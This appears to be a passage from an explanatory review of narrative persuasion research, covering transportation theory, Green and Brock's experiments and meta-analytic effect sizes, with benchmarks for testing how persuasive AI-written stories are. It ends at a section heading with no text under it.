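# Measuring the Persuasive Power of AI-Written Stories

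## What stories, arguments and narrative transportation are

Narrative persuasion is a story's effect on the beliefs, attitudes or behaviour of its audience. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied it for decades, mostly using short stories, films, advertisements and the personal testimonials common in health campaigns. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write such stories on request and in any number. Most tests of AI persuasion give little idea how far these stories change minds, because participants read arguments instead.

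### One claim told two ways

Take the claim that people should keep a working battery in their smoke alarm. As a short argument it might run:

> Keep a working battery in your smoke alarm. The smell of smoke does not reliably wake a sleeper, and a fire can fill a staircase within minutes. A new battery is cheap and quick to fit.

And as a few lines of story:

> The smoke alarm in the hall had been chirping for a week. On Sunday Marta climbed on a chair, took out the battery and put it in the TV remote. On Thursday she fell asleep in front of a film and woke to her son coughing on the stairs. They got out through the kitchen window. She was standing on the lawn in her socks when she noticed she was still holding the remote.

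An argument is a message that states a position and gives reasons or evidence for it, without a plot. A narrative, or story, is a series of events, linked by cause and effect, that happen to one or more characters over time. In *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) list three elements of narrative, taken from the communication researcher Michael Dahlstrom: characters, time and causality. Marta's story has two characters and runs from a Sunday to a Thursday. Each event causes the next, since the chirping makes her remove the battery, so no alarm wakes her. The argument also mentions a fire, but not one that happens on a specific night or to specific people.

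Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, follows earlier writers in tracing the contrast between arguments and stories to Aristotle, who separated *logos*, the domain of logic and reason, from *pathos*, the domain of emotion, poetry and stories. Adornetti notes that scholars long associated persuasion with argument and treated stories as entertainment.

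The argument opens with its claim, but no one in the story voices it, so readers have to infer it from what happens to Marta. A story-consistent attitude is an opinion about the real world that agrees with what a story implies. Most experiments on narrative persuasion measure these attitudes.

Some texts are more narrative than others, a quality that Kinnebrock and Bilandzic called narrativity in *How to Make a Story Work* (2006). They gathered the features that raise it from literary theory, including conflict, events with lasting consequences, a definite time and place, and characters who act on one another. A sentence about Joe going to the library to return a book meets the minimal definition of a narrative, but few people would call it a good story. They borrow a better opening from the theorist Gerald Prince, in which a cat sits on the dog's mat and trouble is already likely. A fire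 officer's one-line report of Marta's evening would keep the characters, the time and the causes, but lose most of what keeps a reader interested. The result of comparing a story with an argument therefore depends on how good a story the researcher chose.

### Transportation

Richard Gerrig, a cognitive psychologist, compared reading to travel in his 1993 book *Experiencing Narrative Worlds*. A traveller leaves home, loses touch with parts of it for a while, and comes back somewhat changed. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, turned this metaphor into something psychologists could measure. They describe narrative transportation as a state in which attention, emotion and mental imagery all focus on the events of a story. A transported reader may not notice someone entering the room and, more important for persuasion, may lose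 sight of facts that contradict the story.

Green and Brock contrasted transportation with elaboration, the careful weighing of a message, which was central to persuasion research at the time. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who are willing and able to think about a message judge it by its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. Someone weighing the smoke-alarm argument may relate it to their own knowledge and memories, such as the price of batteries or the evening the alarm went off over burnt toast, whereas a transported reader concentrates on the scene on Marta's staircase.

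They gave several reasons why beliefs might change in that state. Absorbed readers should do less counterarguing, which means objecting to a message while reading or hearing it. Events in a story can feel like the reader's own experiences, and direct experience forms strong attitudes. Readers also come to care about characters, whose views and misfortunes then affect them more.

In 2002 Green and Brock set the theory out as the transportation-imagery model, in five postulates:

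1. Narrative persuasion happens only with texts that really are narratives, that evoke images, and that bear on something about which the reader has beliefs.
2. Beliefs change to the extent that transportation activates those images.
3. Some readers enter this state more easily than others, for instance because they are good at forming mental pictures.
4. Features of the text matter, such as its craftsmanship and how closely it keeps to narrative form. A label of "fact" or "fiction" does not limit transportation.
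5. The medium and the setting matter, because they leave more or less room for the imagination.

Green and Brock at first expected reading to transport people more than film does, since readers must supply the pictures themselves. Green and other colleagues later found no general difference between text and film, as Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018) recount in *Empowering Stories*. The idea that readers leave the real world behind has also changed. Green and Appel now describe transportation as a process that rises and falls during a story, and they cite a 2023 study by Tchernev and colleagues in which people who were more transported thought more, not less, about themselves and the real world.

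### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually measure transportation with the Transportation Scale, Green and Brock's questionnaire, which readers complete after the story. Eleven of its 15 statements apply to any narrative, including "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" and "The narrative affected me emotionally." The other four are about the reader's images of particular characters or places, so they change with the story. Readers rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Researchers reverse the scores for statements that indicate low transportation, such as "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative."

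Green and Brock added up the ratings, for totals from 15 to 105. Most researchers now average them instead, so scores range from 1 to 7, like the ratings. A total of 75 in the older work corresponds to an average of 5. Markus Appel and colleagues published a six-item short form in 2015, which Isberner and colleagues describe as about as reliable as the full scale.

Both versions rely on a single judgement that readers make from memory after the story ends. They can show that one reader was more absorbed than another, but not where in the story this happened.

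### The founding experiments

Green and Brock used "Murder at the Mall" in the first three of their four experiments. It is a nine-page true story, adapted from a bestseller by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl, Katie, to death in a shopping mall while she is out with her older sister. After reading it, students answered questions about how often stabbings happen, how much freedom psychiatric patients should have, and whether the world is just. The story is relevant to these topics but doesn't discuss them.

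In Experiment 1, Green and Brock split 97 students at the median transportation score. The more transported half thought violence was more common, averaging 11.35 against 10.26 on an index built from two eight-option questions. They also leaned further towards restricting patients' freedom, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Experiment 3 repeated the study with 274 students, and the more transported readers also saw the world as less just. The less transported half in Experiment 1 still averaged about 4.2 on the 1-to-7 scale, above its midpoint, so these comparisons are between very absorbed and fairly absorbed readers.

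Experiment 2 examined fault-finding in 69 students. After the questionnaires, they went back through the story and circled every "false note", anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense, in a task Green and Brock named after Pinocchio. Highly transported readers made 4.13 circles on average, compared with 10.52 for less transported readers. This large gap fits the idea that absorption makes readers less critical. But the readers circled false notes on a second pass, when they were no longer absorbed, and those who found the story clumsy from the start might have both circled more and been less absorbed for that reason.

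All three studies have that ambiguity, because nobody had assigned readers to be more or less transported. Green and Brock addressed part of it in a side study of 50 students who had reported their beliefs five to nine weeks earlier. Those beliefs did not predict who became transported, so the results do not simply reflect people enjoying a story they already agreed with. Attempts to control transportation directly mostly failed. In Experiment 2, some students were told to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old, but several reported that they had become absorbed in the story and forgotten the task.

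Experiment 4 used a milder text, "Two Were Left", in which a boy and his dog, starving on an ice floe, each refrain from killing the other until a pilot rescues them. This time the word-hunting instruction lowered average transportation, from 63.81 to 58.97 on the 15-to-105 scale. It also lowered agreement with beliefs about loyalty and friendship, from 4.86 to 4.65 on a 7-point scale. People who had not read the story averaged 4.50. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that transportation causes belief change, since the text was the same and only the way of reading differed. But word-hunters also remembered slightly less of the story, and when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on the recall test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically reliable. It remained reliable when they measured comprehension by the story elements that readers mentioned in their own words.

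In all four experiments, some readers were told that the story was fact and others that it was fiction. The label made no consistent difference to transportation or beliefs. Many readers of "Murder at the Mall" could not recall which label they had seen, which makes the early results hard to interpret. In Experiment 4, readers had to confirm which label they had seen before they began the story, and the label still made no difference.

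### Reading the numbers

The people in Experiment 4 who did not read "Two Were Left" formed a control group, which lets researchers see how people would have answered without reading the story. Some of them read nothing, and others read a story on an unrelated subject, which researchers later called a placebo story.

Effect sizes make results from different scales comparable. One effect size, *d*, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. All readers of "Two Were Left" together averaged 4.75, the control group averaged 4.50, and the standard deviation was about 0.6, so *d* is 0.25 / 0.6, or roughly 0.4. By a common convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

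The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. For small effects and groups of equal size, *r* is about half of *d*. In *Functional Brain Connectivity During Narrative Processing Relates to Transportation and Story Influence*, Vaccaro, Scott and colleagues (2021) played two podcast stories to 36 people. Transportation into a story about a neighbour's cancer correlated at *r* = .43 with willingness to donate to cancer research. It also correlated at .38 with willingness to sign a petition about hitchhiking, which the cancer story does not mention. Part of the link may therefore come from some people being generous or giving high ratings to everything. A meta-analysis pools the effect sizes from many studies of one question into a single estimate, usually giving larger studies more weight.

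The control group's task affects what a study can show. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) showed people an episode of *The X-Files* about a global conspiracy. The control group answered questions about conspiracy beliefs before watching, and the other group answered them afterward. The episode did not persuade viewers, and in one of the two studies the control group agreed slightly more with two of the beliefs. Adornetti objects that nobody had measured what both groups believed beforehand, and recommends questioning everyone before and after, with an unrelated story for the control group. Random assignment makes a large initial difference between the groups unlikely, but it is still better to measure it.

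### Neighbours of transportation

Several other scales measure much the same experience. Rick Busselle and Helena Bilandzic's narrative engagement scale separately measures understanding of the story, attention, emotion, and the sense of being in the story's world. Green and Appel report that its total scores correlate with the Transportation Scale at .73 to .86, about as high as can be expected for two questionnaires on the same experience. The Story World Absorption Scale, by Moniek Kuijpers and colleagues, divides absorption into attention, emotional engagement, mental imagery, and a narrower "transportation" that covers only the feeling of having entered the story world. It correlates with the Transportation Scale at about .65. The separate parts are useful to a researcher who suspects that two stories absorb people in different ways, but the choice of scale matters less for a single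 overall score.

Identification differs from transportation in that the reader temporarily takes on a character's perspective and goals. A reader who identifies with Marta wants the chirping to stop, while one who is transported without identifying may be silently telling her to put the battery back. The two states often occur together, but different features of a text affect them. Green and Appel cite a meta-analysis of 16 health-promotion studies in which first-person narration raised identification compared with third-person narration but had no statistically significant effect on transportation.

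Presence, a term from virtual reality research, is the sense of being physically in a place or with a person that one experiences only through a medium. Presence questionnaires often include items about control over one's surroundings, which make little sense for a printed story.

### Rival and additional routes to persuasion

If transportation causes persuasion, then reducing it without changing the text should weaken the change in beliefs. Few experiments have shown this. Isberner and colleagues list studies in which the manipulation did not alter transportation, and others in which it altered transportation but not beliefs. In their own work, they showed people a good or a bad review before the story. A good review led readers of a story with a strong heroine to feel more in control of their own lives. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate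 state, this effect passed through both transportation and identification.

Green and Brock held that readers stop counterarguing because they are transported. Kinnebrock and Bilandzic point out that the order may equally be the reverse, with readers becoming transported only if nothing in the text provokes an objection. A researcher could investigate this by planting a factual error halfway through a story and tracking absorption from moment to moment. If objections come first, absorption should drop at the error and stay low.

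In 2002, Michael Slater and Donna Rouner adapted Petty and Cacioppo's theory to stories, calling the result the extended elaboration likelihood model. They argued that interest in the plot and identification with characters both keep readers from counterarguing, provided that the persuasive content stays in the background. If a fire officer walked across the lawn and lectured Marta on batteries, the message would be clearer, but the model predicts that the story would be less persuasive.

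The entertainment overcoming resistance model, which Emily Moyer-Gusé proposed in 2008, links features of entertainment to the kinds of resistance they should reduce. Resistance includes counterarguing, reactance and other ways of fending off a message. Reactance is the anger and negative thoughts that arise when a message seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. A story that does not look like an attempt to persuade should provoke little reactance. Transportation and identification should reduce counterarguing, and identification should also weaken the belief that misfortune happens to other people. So if readers learn beforehand that Marta's story is meant to change their minds, reactance should rise and the story's effect should shrink. Readers who identify with her should rate their own risk of a fire higher, even if they already had a favourable opinion of smoke alarms.

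The identification account holds that a story's persuasive effect depends on which character's viewpoint the reader takes. The test is to tell the same evening once from Marta's viewpoint and once from her son's, and see whether readers' beliefs follow the narrator's. Liking a character seems to explain less. Transported readers of "Murder at the Mall" rated Katie and her sibling more warmly, but in Experiment 3 Green and Brock found signs that liking mediated the effect of transportation on only one of the four beliefs they measured.

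Stories also remind people of their own lives. Jeffrey Strange and Cynthia Leung called these connections "remindings" in 1999 and argued that a story persuades partly by calling up memories that agree with it. For example, a reader who once took the battery out of an alarm already has a memory that supports Marta's story. This account fits poorly with the original claim that transported readers lose access to their own experience, but better with the later view that absorption comes and goes. It implies that readers who report more memories consistent with the story should change their beliefs more, and that readers whose experience contradicts it should become critical. The evidence so far is mixed. In Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), 152 students read about a gay man attending his college fraternity reunion. Students with relevant experience were more transported,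 but transportation was correlated with story-consistent beliefs whether or not students had such experience.

### What a test built on arguments could miss

Researchers who test arguments normally ask people how much they agree with the argument's position. For Marta's story, that question would measure only one of several effects. Readers might also come away thinking that house fires are common, or that exhausted parents deserve more sympathy. Green and Brock found differences even in beliefs only loosely related to what their story said, such as whether crime pays.

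Standard ways of recording people's thoughts can also miss how they respond to a story. In argument research, participants list their thoughts and the researcher sorts them into those for and against the message. When Green and Brock tried this, readers of "Murder at the Mall" wrote things like "Horrifying", or that the sister would be scarred for life. They were reacting to the story, but nothing on their lists counted as agreement or objection. A researcher might conclude that readers had accepted the message because they listed no objections, or that it had no effect on them because they listed no agreement.

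Skill at writing arguments and skill at writing stories may also be only weakly related. Green and Brock suggested that stories could help speakers who have little credibility or no good arguments. If they are right, a language model that writes weak arguments could still write a persuasive story.

Green and Brock thought that arguments might have the advantage at first, because they state their claim openly, but that beliefs formed through stories would last longer. They took no measurements after the reading session. Appel and Richter (2007) later found that a fictional narrative had a stronger effect two weeks after reading than immediately after. Measuring beliefs only on the day of reading could therefore produce the wrong ranking of stories and arguments.

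## What meta-analyses say about the persuasive effect of stories

On average, a story moves its audience's opinions by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to those of people who received nothing relevant. The gap seems to narrow when the comparison group receives an argument with the same content, and it nearly disappears when that group receives statistics. Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from citing the result of one comparison as if it were the result of another.

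Sun, Li and Wang (2025), in *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion*, examined 17 meta-analyses from 1997 to 2023. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, reviewed 30 systematic reviews and found an overall advantage for stories. The evidence was mixed when researchers compared stories with statistics, and clearer when they used other controls. Ma and Nan noted that the quality of the reviews varied, with recent ones generally better.

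### Story against no message

Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment*, assembled the largest collection of experiments so far, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. In 63 of their 77 comparisons, the control group received either no message or a placebo. In one experiment described in the appendix, 193 people watched either *Friends* or *Little Mosque on the Prairie*, a sitcom meant to increase understanding of Western Muslims. In another, 408 students watched either *The Hunger Games* or a *Fast and Furious* film, or watched nothing, and then answered questions about political action. In a third, Rwandan villagers listened for a year to a radio drama about ethnic reconciliation, while a control group listened to one about reproductive health and HIV.

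Rahmani and colleagues expressed every effect in standard deviations of the control group and used a statistical model that kept an experiment with ten outcome measures from counting ten times. The average effect was 0.276 on attitudes, 0.316 on beliefs, 0.299 on intentions and 0.21 on behaviour. Across all outcomes it was 0.236, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.139 to 0.332.

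If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.276 means that the average member of the story's audience scores higher than about 61% of the control group. On a 7-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, the same effect is a shift of about 0.4 points. The effect of "Two Were Left" in Green and Brock's fourth experiment was somewhat larger.

Stories had little effect on two other outcomes, or too few researchers measured them to tell. The estimated effect on priorities (how important people consider an issue) was 0.163 from four studies, and the effect on social norms (what people think others do or approve of) was 0.058 from eight. Both intervals include zero. A story may therefore change a viewer's own opinion of an issue without changing what they think other people believe.

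Films and programmes made to educate had an average effect of 0.233, about the same as the 0.241 for those made mainly to entertain. Researchers tended to test the two on different topics and in different settings, so the similarity doesn't prove that intent to persuade is irrelevant, but it suggests that a test should not look only at stories written as propaganda. Effects on prejudice appeared somewhat larger than effects on other subjects, though the difference was not statistically significant.

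This collection contains no written stories, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in AI-written fiction. Rahmani and colleagues included only film, television, radio and podcasts, and searched for studies from 2009 to 2020. Almost three-quarters of the papers came from the United States. One coding decision also pushes the averages up. When the original researchers had not clearly predicted an effect's direction, Rahmani and colleagues recorded its size without its sign, so results of +0.1 and −0.1 would average 0.1 instead of zero. How much this matters depends on how many findings they coded that way.

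Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found correlations between exposure to a story and agreement with it of .17 for beliefs, .19 for attitudes, .17 for intentions and .23 for behaviour, equivalent to *d* values between 0.34 and 0.46. The medium of the story made no difference to the size of the pooled effects. The figure for behaviour is the highest but also the least certain, because it comes from five studies with 978 people, while the other three each come from at least 28 studies and more than 5,000 people.

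Braddock and Dillard's estimates are higher than the newer ones, although most of them fall within the newer work's wide confidence intervals. Braddock and Dillard also found signs of moderators (features that make an effect larger or smaller) that they could not identify. Something about the stories, audiences or topics makes some effects much larger than others, and neither medium nor research design explains the difference. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any single story.

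### Story against argument

Comparing people who receive a story with people who receive no message can show that the story had an effect, but not that the plot mattered, since a plain statement of the same facts might have worked as well. To test this, researchers compare the story with a content-matched argument, a non-narrative message that makes the same claims. In one experiment, researchers mailed 774 women in Los Angeles one of two 11-minute films about cervical cancer and its prevention, either a drama or an interview with a doctor.

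Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons of stories with arguments, in 12 papers. Stories were more persuasive by 0.231 on average, but the interval runs from −0.133 to 0.595. The data are therefore compatible with a small advantage for arguments, and also with an advantage for stories larger than their average effect against no message at all. This result is not evidence that the two formats are equally persuasive.

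The estimate of 0.231 also looks too high. If stories were more persuasive than no message by 0.236 and more persuasive than arguments by 0.231, arguments would have almost no effect, which is hard to believe. The two figures come from different sets of experiments, so subtracting them is only a rough check. But most of the apparent advantage comes from attitudes, where the estimate is 0.444 and the interval runs from −0.541 to 1.429. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that stories may be only slightly more persuasive than arguments.

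In *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, Oschatz and Marker (2020) also pooled 14 studies, nearly all on health. Participants received a single story or non-narrative message and answered questions immediately and again later. Six of the studies used print. Stories had an immediate advantage of 0.14, and this time the interval excluded zero.

The table gives the advantage of stories over non-narrative messages in both meta-analyses, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

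| Outcome | Rahmani and colleagues, all measurement times | Oschatz and Marker, immediate | Oschatz and Marker, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.60) | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Attitudes | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Beliefs | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.34) |
| Intentions | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.23) |
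| Behaviour | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) | – | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.28) |

The estimates behind "no significant difference" and "a significant advantage" are compatible. They differ mainly in precision, partly because the two teams used different statistical methods. Both teams had many outcomes from few studies, and outcomes from the same study tend to err in the same direction. Rahmani and colleagues used a method that produces wide intervals when there are few studies. Oschatz and Marker used a different kind of model, and they acknowledge that some statisticians recommend the first method for collections of fewer than 25 studies. Their interval may therefore be somewhat too narrow.

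An advantage of about 0.14 also fits earlier work. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found an overall correlation of .063, or a *d* of about 0.13. Audio and video stories had a significant effect in that analysis, and printed ones did not. Oschatz and Marker's immediate results show the opposite pattern, with an advantage of 0.23 for printed stories and 0.08 for audio-visual ones, but that difference could easily be chance. Given these mixed results and Braddock and Dillard's null result, there is no good reason to assume that written stories are weaker or stronger than audio and video ones.

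All these experiments gave participants a message and expected them to read, watch or listen to it, but outside an experiment people can choose whether to do so. Rahmani and colleagues point out that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract people who would never sit through a lecture on the same subject. In several of the studies they collected, participants enjoyed the story more than the equivalent non-narrative message. However, none of the studies comparing the two formats let people decline the message, so nobody has measured how large this advantage is.

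### Story against statistics

An older dispute is about what researchers call statistical and narrative evidence. A campaign for smoke alarms uses statistical evidence if it cites the number of people who die each year in homes without a working alarm, and narrative evidence if it tells what happened to Marta.

Allen et al. pooled 15 early investigations and found statistics more persuasive than narratives, at *r* = .101. A much larger meta-analysis from 2023, with 65 pairs of messages and 13,113 participants, found practically no difference, with a correlation of 0.016 in favour of narrative evidence and an interval from −0.014 to 0.045. The top of that interval corresponds to a *d* of only 0.09. Narrative evidence was more persuasive in health messages that urged preventive measures, and on health topics when the participants were not students.

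The average combines outcomes that stories and statistics affect differently. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), Zebregs and colleagues analysed beliefs, attitudes and intentions separately. Statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while narratives influenced intentions more. The researchers argue that this is because numbers, beliefs and attitudes mostly involve thinking, while stories and intentions have more to do with feeling. For example, a statistic about fires may do more to convince people that alarms save lives, and Marta's story may do more to get them to buy a battery.

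Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found a similar division in environmental messages. Narrative evidence raised people's perceived risk and their intention to act. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on circumstances, and was stronger when the numbers concerned the audience's own area. Video strengthened the effect of narratives on perceived risk. Narratives also worked when their message was implicit, whereas statistics raised perceived risk and intentions when the message was explicit. This is consistent with the idea that a story can let its audience draw the conclusion.

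### Why the verdicts differ

The choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement. When the control group receives nothing, the measured effect reflects everything the story conveys, including facts that any format could convey. Comparing the story with an argument that has the same content isolates the effect of the format. Stories are even less likely to outperform statistics, which are often the best evidence an argument can offer.

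What counts as a story also differs between these literatures. Rahmani and colleagues include feature films and months of radio drama. In research on evidence, the narrative can be a single example in a message that is otherwise an explicit argument, and Allen et al. treat "narrative" and "example" as the same thing. Such a message is low in narrativity and gives readers little to become absorbed in, so finding that it persuades no better than a statistic is weak evidence about the effect of a well-made short story.

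The advantage of stories also depends on the outcome measured. Stories had no detectable advantage over non-narrative messages on beliefs in either the immediate or the combined column above, with estimates of 0.01 and 0.02. This makes sense if the questions were about facts, since facts are explicit in an argument. Stories have a more consistent advantage on intentions, both in Oschatz and Marker's data and in the work on statistics. The effect on attitudes is disputed, because Zebregs and colleagues found an advantage for statistics and Oschatz and Marker found one for stories. The result of a review that averages over outcomes therefore depends on which ones the original researchers measured.

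### Transportation and persuasion

Other meta-analyses test whether people who are more absorbed in a story also agree with it more. The correlations are much larger than those for exposure. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 76 articles on narrative transportation, they were .44 for attitudes, .31 for intentions and .26 for beliefs. The strongest correlation was with emotional responses, at .57. The correlation with critical thoughts was −.20, which is weak support for the theory that absorption persuades people by reducing their objections.

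These figures include a correction for measurement error. Unreliable questionnaires make correlations look weaker than they are, so the analysts divided each correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability. For example, an observed correlation of .40 with an outcome measured at a reliability of .80 becomes .40/√.80, or about .45. The average correlation across all outcomes was .34 in studies that used Green and Brock's Transportation Scale and .56 in studies that used other scales.

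In a broader meta-analysis, involvement with entertainment media had an average correlation of .27 with persuasive outcomes. The analysis covered transportation as well as identification, perceived similarity to characters, and the one-sided relationships audiences form with them. The lower figure is unsurprising given that mixture, and it is still well above the correlations for exposure.

van Laer, Feiereisen and Visconti (2019), in *Storytelling in the digital era*, updated the 2014 work with 138 effect sizes from 64 articles, and asked when the link between transportation and persuasion is strongest. The correlation was .45 for commercial stories and .29 for others. It was .40 for stories by ordinary users and .29 for those by professionals, and .37 for people who received the story alone compared with .27 for people in company. Someone reading a chatbot's story alone on a phone resembles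 the solitary audience in this analysis. But the comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, so they don't show that solitude itself strengthens the effect.

It would be a mistake to convert the 2014 average correlation over all outcomes, .36, into a *d* of nearly 0.8 and treat that as the persuasive effect of stories. The correlation compares members of one audience with each other, not with people who never received the story. Suppose Marta's story changed nobody's mind, but people who already worried about fires found it more gripping. Transportation would still correlate with favourable attitudes to smoke alarms, although the average effect of the story would be zero.

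To connect the two kinds of evidence, Oschatz and Marker used seven studies that had measured transportation to estimate how much of the immediate advantage of stories over non-narrative messages works through it. Receiving a story raised transportation (coefficient .21), but transportation was only weakly related to the outcomes after controlling for message type (.05). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of about .01, compared with a direct effect, which bypasses transportation, of .13.

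On these numbers, transportation accounts for less than a tenth of the advantage of stories. Oschatz and Marker take the result as confirmation that transportation is a mediator, because the indirect effect was statistically significant, but they warn that they had few studies and little statistical power. In the delayed data, the indirect effect was no longer significant. But the effect was small even in the immediate data, so either most of the advantage comes from something other than transportation, or questionnaires given after the story measure transportation too crudely to capture its full effect.

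### How long the effects last

Oschatz and Marker set out three possibilities for how the persuasive effects of stories and arguments change after the first day. Both effects might fade at the same rate. The effect of stories might fade faster, because absorbed readers do less of the careful thinking that makes attitudes last. Or it might fade more slowly or even grow, because readers keep thinking about the characters. Appel and Richter's experiment supported the last possibility.

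The pooled data suggest that the effects of stories and of the messages they were compared with fade equally. Follow-ups took place 1 to 180 days after the message, with an average of 62 days. Stories then had an advantage of 0.16, which was not significantly different from the initial 0.14. They also had an advantage of 0.15 on measures of what people had done since the message.

A story's advantage over an argument can stay the same even as both lose much of their effect on opinions. If the story's effect falls from 0.40 to 0.25 and the argument's from 0.26 to 0.11, the difference is 0.14 both times.

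The advantage may be less stable than it seems. Oschatz and Marker related its size to the number of days since the message and found a significant coefficient of −.002, which they described as close to zero. That is the change per day, so over 60 days it amounts to about 0.12, which is most of the advantage. The figure comes from comparing studies with different delays, so it may reflect something other than time. It is still a reason not to assume that a story's lead over an argument lasts for months.

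Rahmani and colleagues found that stories, compared with no message, had an average effect of 0.268 immediately and 0.199 after delays of a week to two years. The difference was not significant, and here too the early and late measurements come largely from different experiments. Online studies, for instance, almost never included a long follow-up. Studies that questioned people at both times provide better evidence, and the effect declined in almost all of them. Some effects still lasted more than a year. A story's effect therefore seems likely to fade slowly, and stories that become more persuasive with time seem to be exceptions.

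### Settings and publication bias

Stories tend to show larger persuasive effects in the laboratory than in the field. Rahmani and colleagues compared stories with no message or a placebo and found an average effect of 0.322 in laboratory experiments, 0.276 online and 0.112 in the field. The interval for field experiments runs from −0.080 to 0.303, so the average effect there could be zero. Oschatz and Marker found a similar gap when they compared the delayed effects of stories and non-narrative messages. The advantage of stories was 0.36 in the laboratory and 0.11 in the field, but only four of their studies took place in a laboratory.

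Attention probably explains some of this. A student in a laboratory has little to do except watch the film. In a field experiment in Mexico, researchers invited rural residents to listen to a radio soap opera about violence against women, and some may have stayed at home or paid little attention. The settings also differ in their participants, topics and delays, so stronger evidence comes from a study by Wilke and colleagues, cited by Rahmani and colleagues, in which the same story had larger effects in laboratory-like conditions than in the field.

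Small field effects can still matter in a large population. Field experiments can also measure behaviour that matters more than what most laboratory studies measure, such as what families eat. In one Indian experiment from the same collection, an entertaining video promoting iron-fortified salt raised use of the salt by 5.5 percentage points.

Publication bias could inflate all these averages. It arises when journals publish significant results more readily than null ones, or when researchers don't submit their null results. Because a small study needs a large effect to reach significance, this bias tends to make small published studies show larger effects than big ones. Rahmani and colleagues checked all 377 of their findings for this pattern and found almost no relationship between study size and effect size. Oschatz and Marker found no significant sign of it in their delayed results either,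 although a test with only 14 studies has little chance of detecting it.

van Laer and colleagues used another check, which asks how many unseen studies with zero effect it would take to make the average correlation non-significant. Their answers ranged from 5,865 to 81,478. Such numbers make it very unlikely that the link between transportation and persuasion is entirely an artefact. They do not show how much smaller the link would be if every study had reached print.

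None of these checks would detect whether a researcher had measured six outcomes and reported only the best two, which can inflate the results of large studies as well as small ones. So although there is little evidence of publication bias in this literature, an evaluator planning a new test would be wise to expect results somewhat below the published averages.

### What a test of AI stories should expect

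The ranges below are judgements based on these meta-analyses, for an average over many stories. Positive values favour the story.

| Comparison | Plausible range of *d* | Best single guess |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo story or no message, laboratory or online, same day | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.25 to 0.3 |
| Placebo story or no message, after a week or more | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Placebo story or no message, field experiment | 0 to 0.3 | 0.1 |
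| Content-matched argument, same day | 0 to 0.25 | 0.15, and near zero for beliefs |
| Statistical evidence | −0.2 to 0.1 | near zero |

A correlation of .25 to .45 between transportation and attitudes would also be normal, but it belongs in a separate column of any report because it does not measure the change the story caused.

These benchmarks come from stories made by people. A language model's stories could be more or less persuasive, but the benchmarks still help in judging a result. An AI-written story that beats a placebo by 0.3 is about as persuasive as an ordinary film or radio drama in an experiment. If it beat a good content-matched argument by the same amount, and the advantage held across new stories and topics, that would be a much stronger result than human-made stories have achieved.

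## Whether people resist stories less than arguments

On average, people resist stories slightly less than non-narrative messages, but the same story can provoke fewer objections than an argument in one audience and more in another. Researchers know less about whether warnings, labels and corrections protect people from stories, because few experiments have tested any of these defences on both a story and an argument.

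The usual explanation for lower resistance starts with readers having no reason to be on their guard, because Marta's story doesn't look like a safety campaign. The plot then takes up the attention they would need to find objections. Objecting would also spoil the experience, because a reader who stops to ask whether smoke really fails to wake people is no longer absorbed in the story. What happened to Marta also gives readers little to dispute, unlike a statistic about fires. On this account, readers therefore object less to the opinion the story implies.

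Any of these steps can fail. Readers may recognise that a story is part of a campaign, or find the plot too dull to hold their attention. Even if they raise fewer objections, this will change their opinions only if the missing objections would have prevented the change.

### The size of the difference

*Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) pooled nine experiments that compared narratives with non-narrative messages. Narratives produced less resistance (*d* = −0.213 across 15 effect sizes). The analysis covered several forms of resistance, which Green and Appel list as counterarguing, anger, a sense of threatened freedom, and disparagement of the message.

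If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a story showed less resistance than about 58% of those who received the other message. On a 7-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.4, the difference is 0.3 points.

Ratcliff and Sun also pooled 63 effect sizes from 25 studies of whether people who were more engaged in a story resisted it less. More engaged people did resist less, but the correlation was only −.131. Squaring it gives 0.017, so differences in engagement account for less than 2% of the differences in resistance.

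Even this weak link doesn't show that engagement lowers resistance, because objections may instead keep readers from becoming absorbed, as Kinnebrock and Bilandzic pointed out. Most researchers ask about absorption and objections in the same questionnaire, so they can't tell which came first. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe acknowledge this limit in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (2021).

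### One story, three audiences

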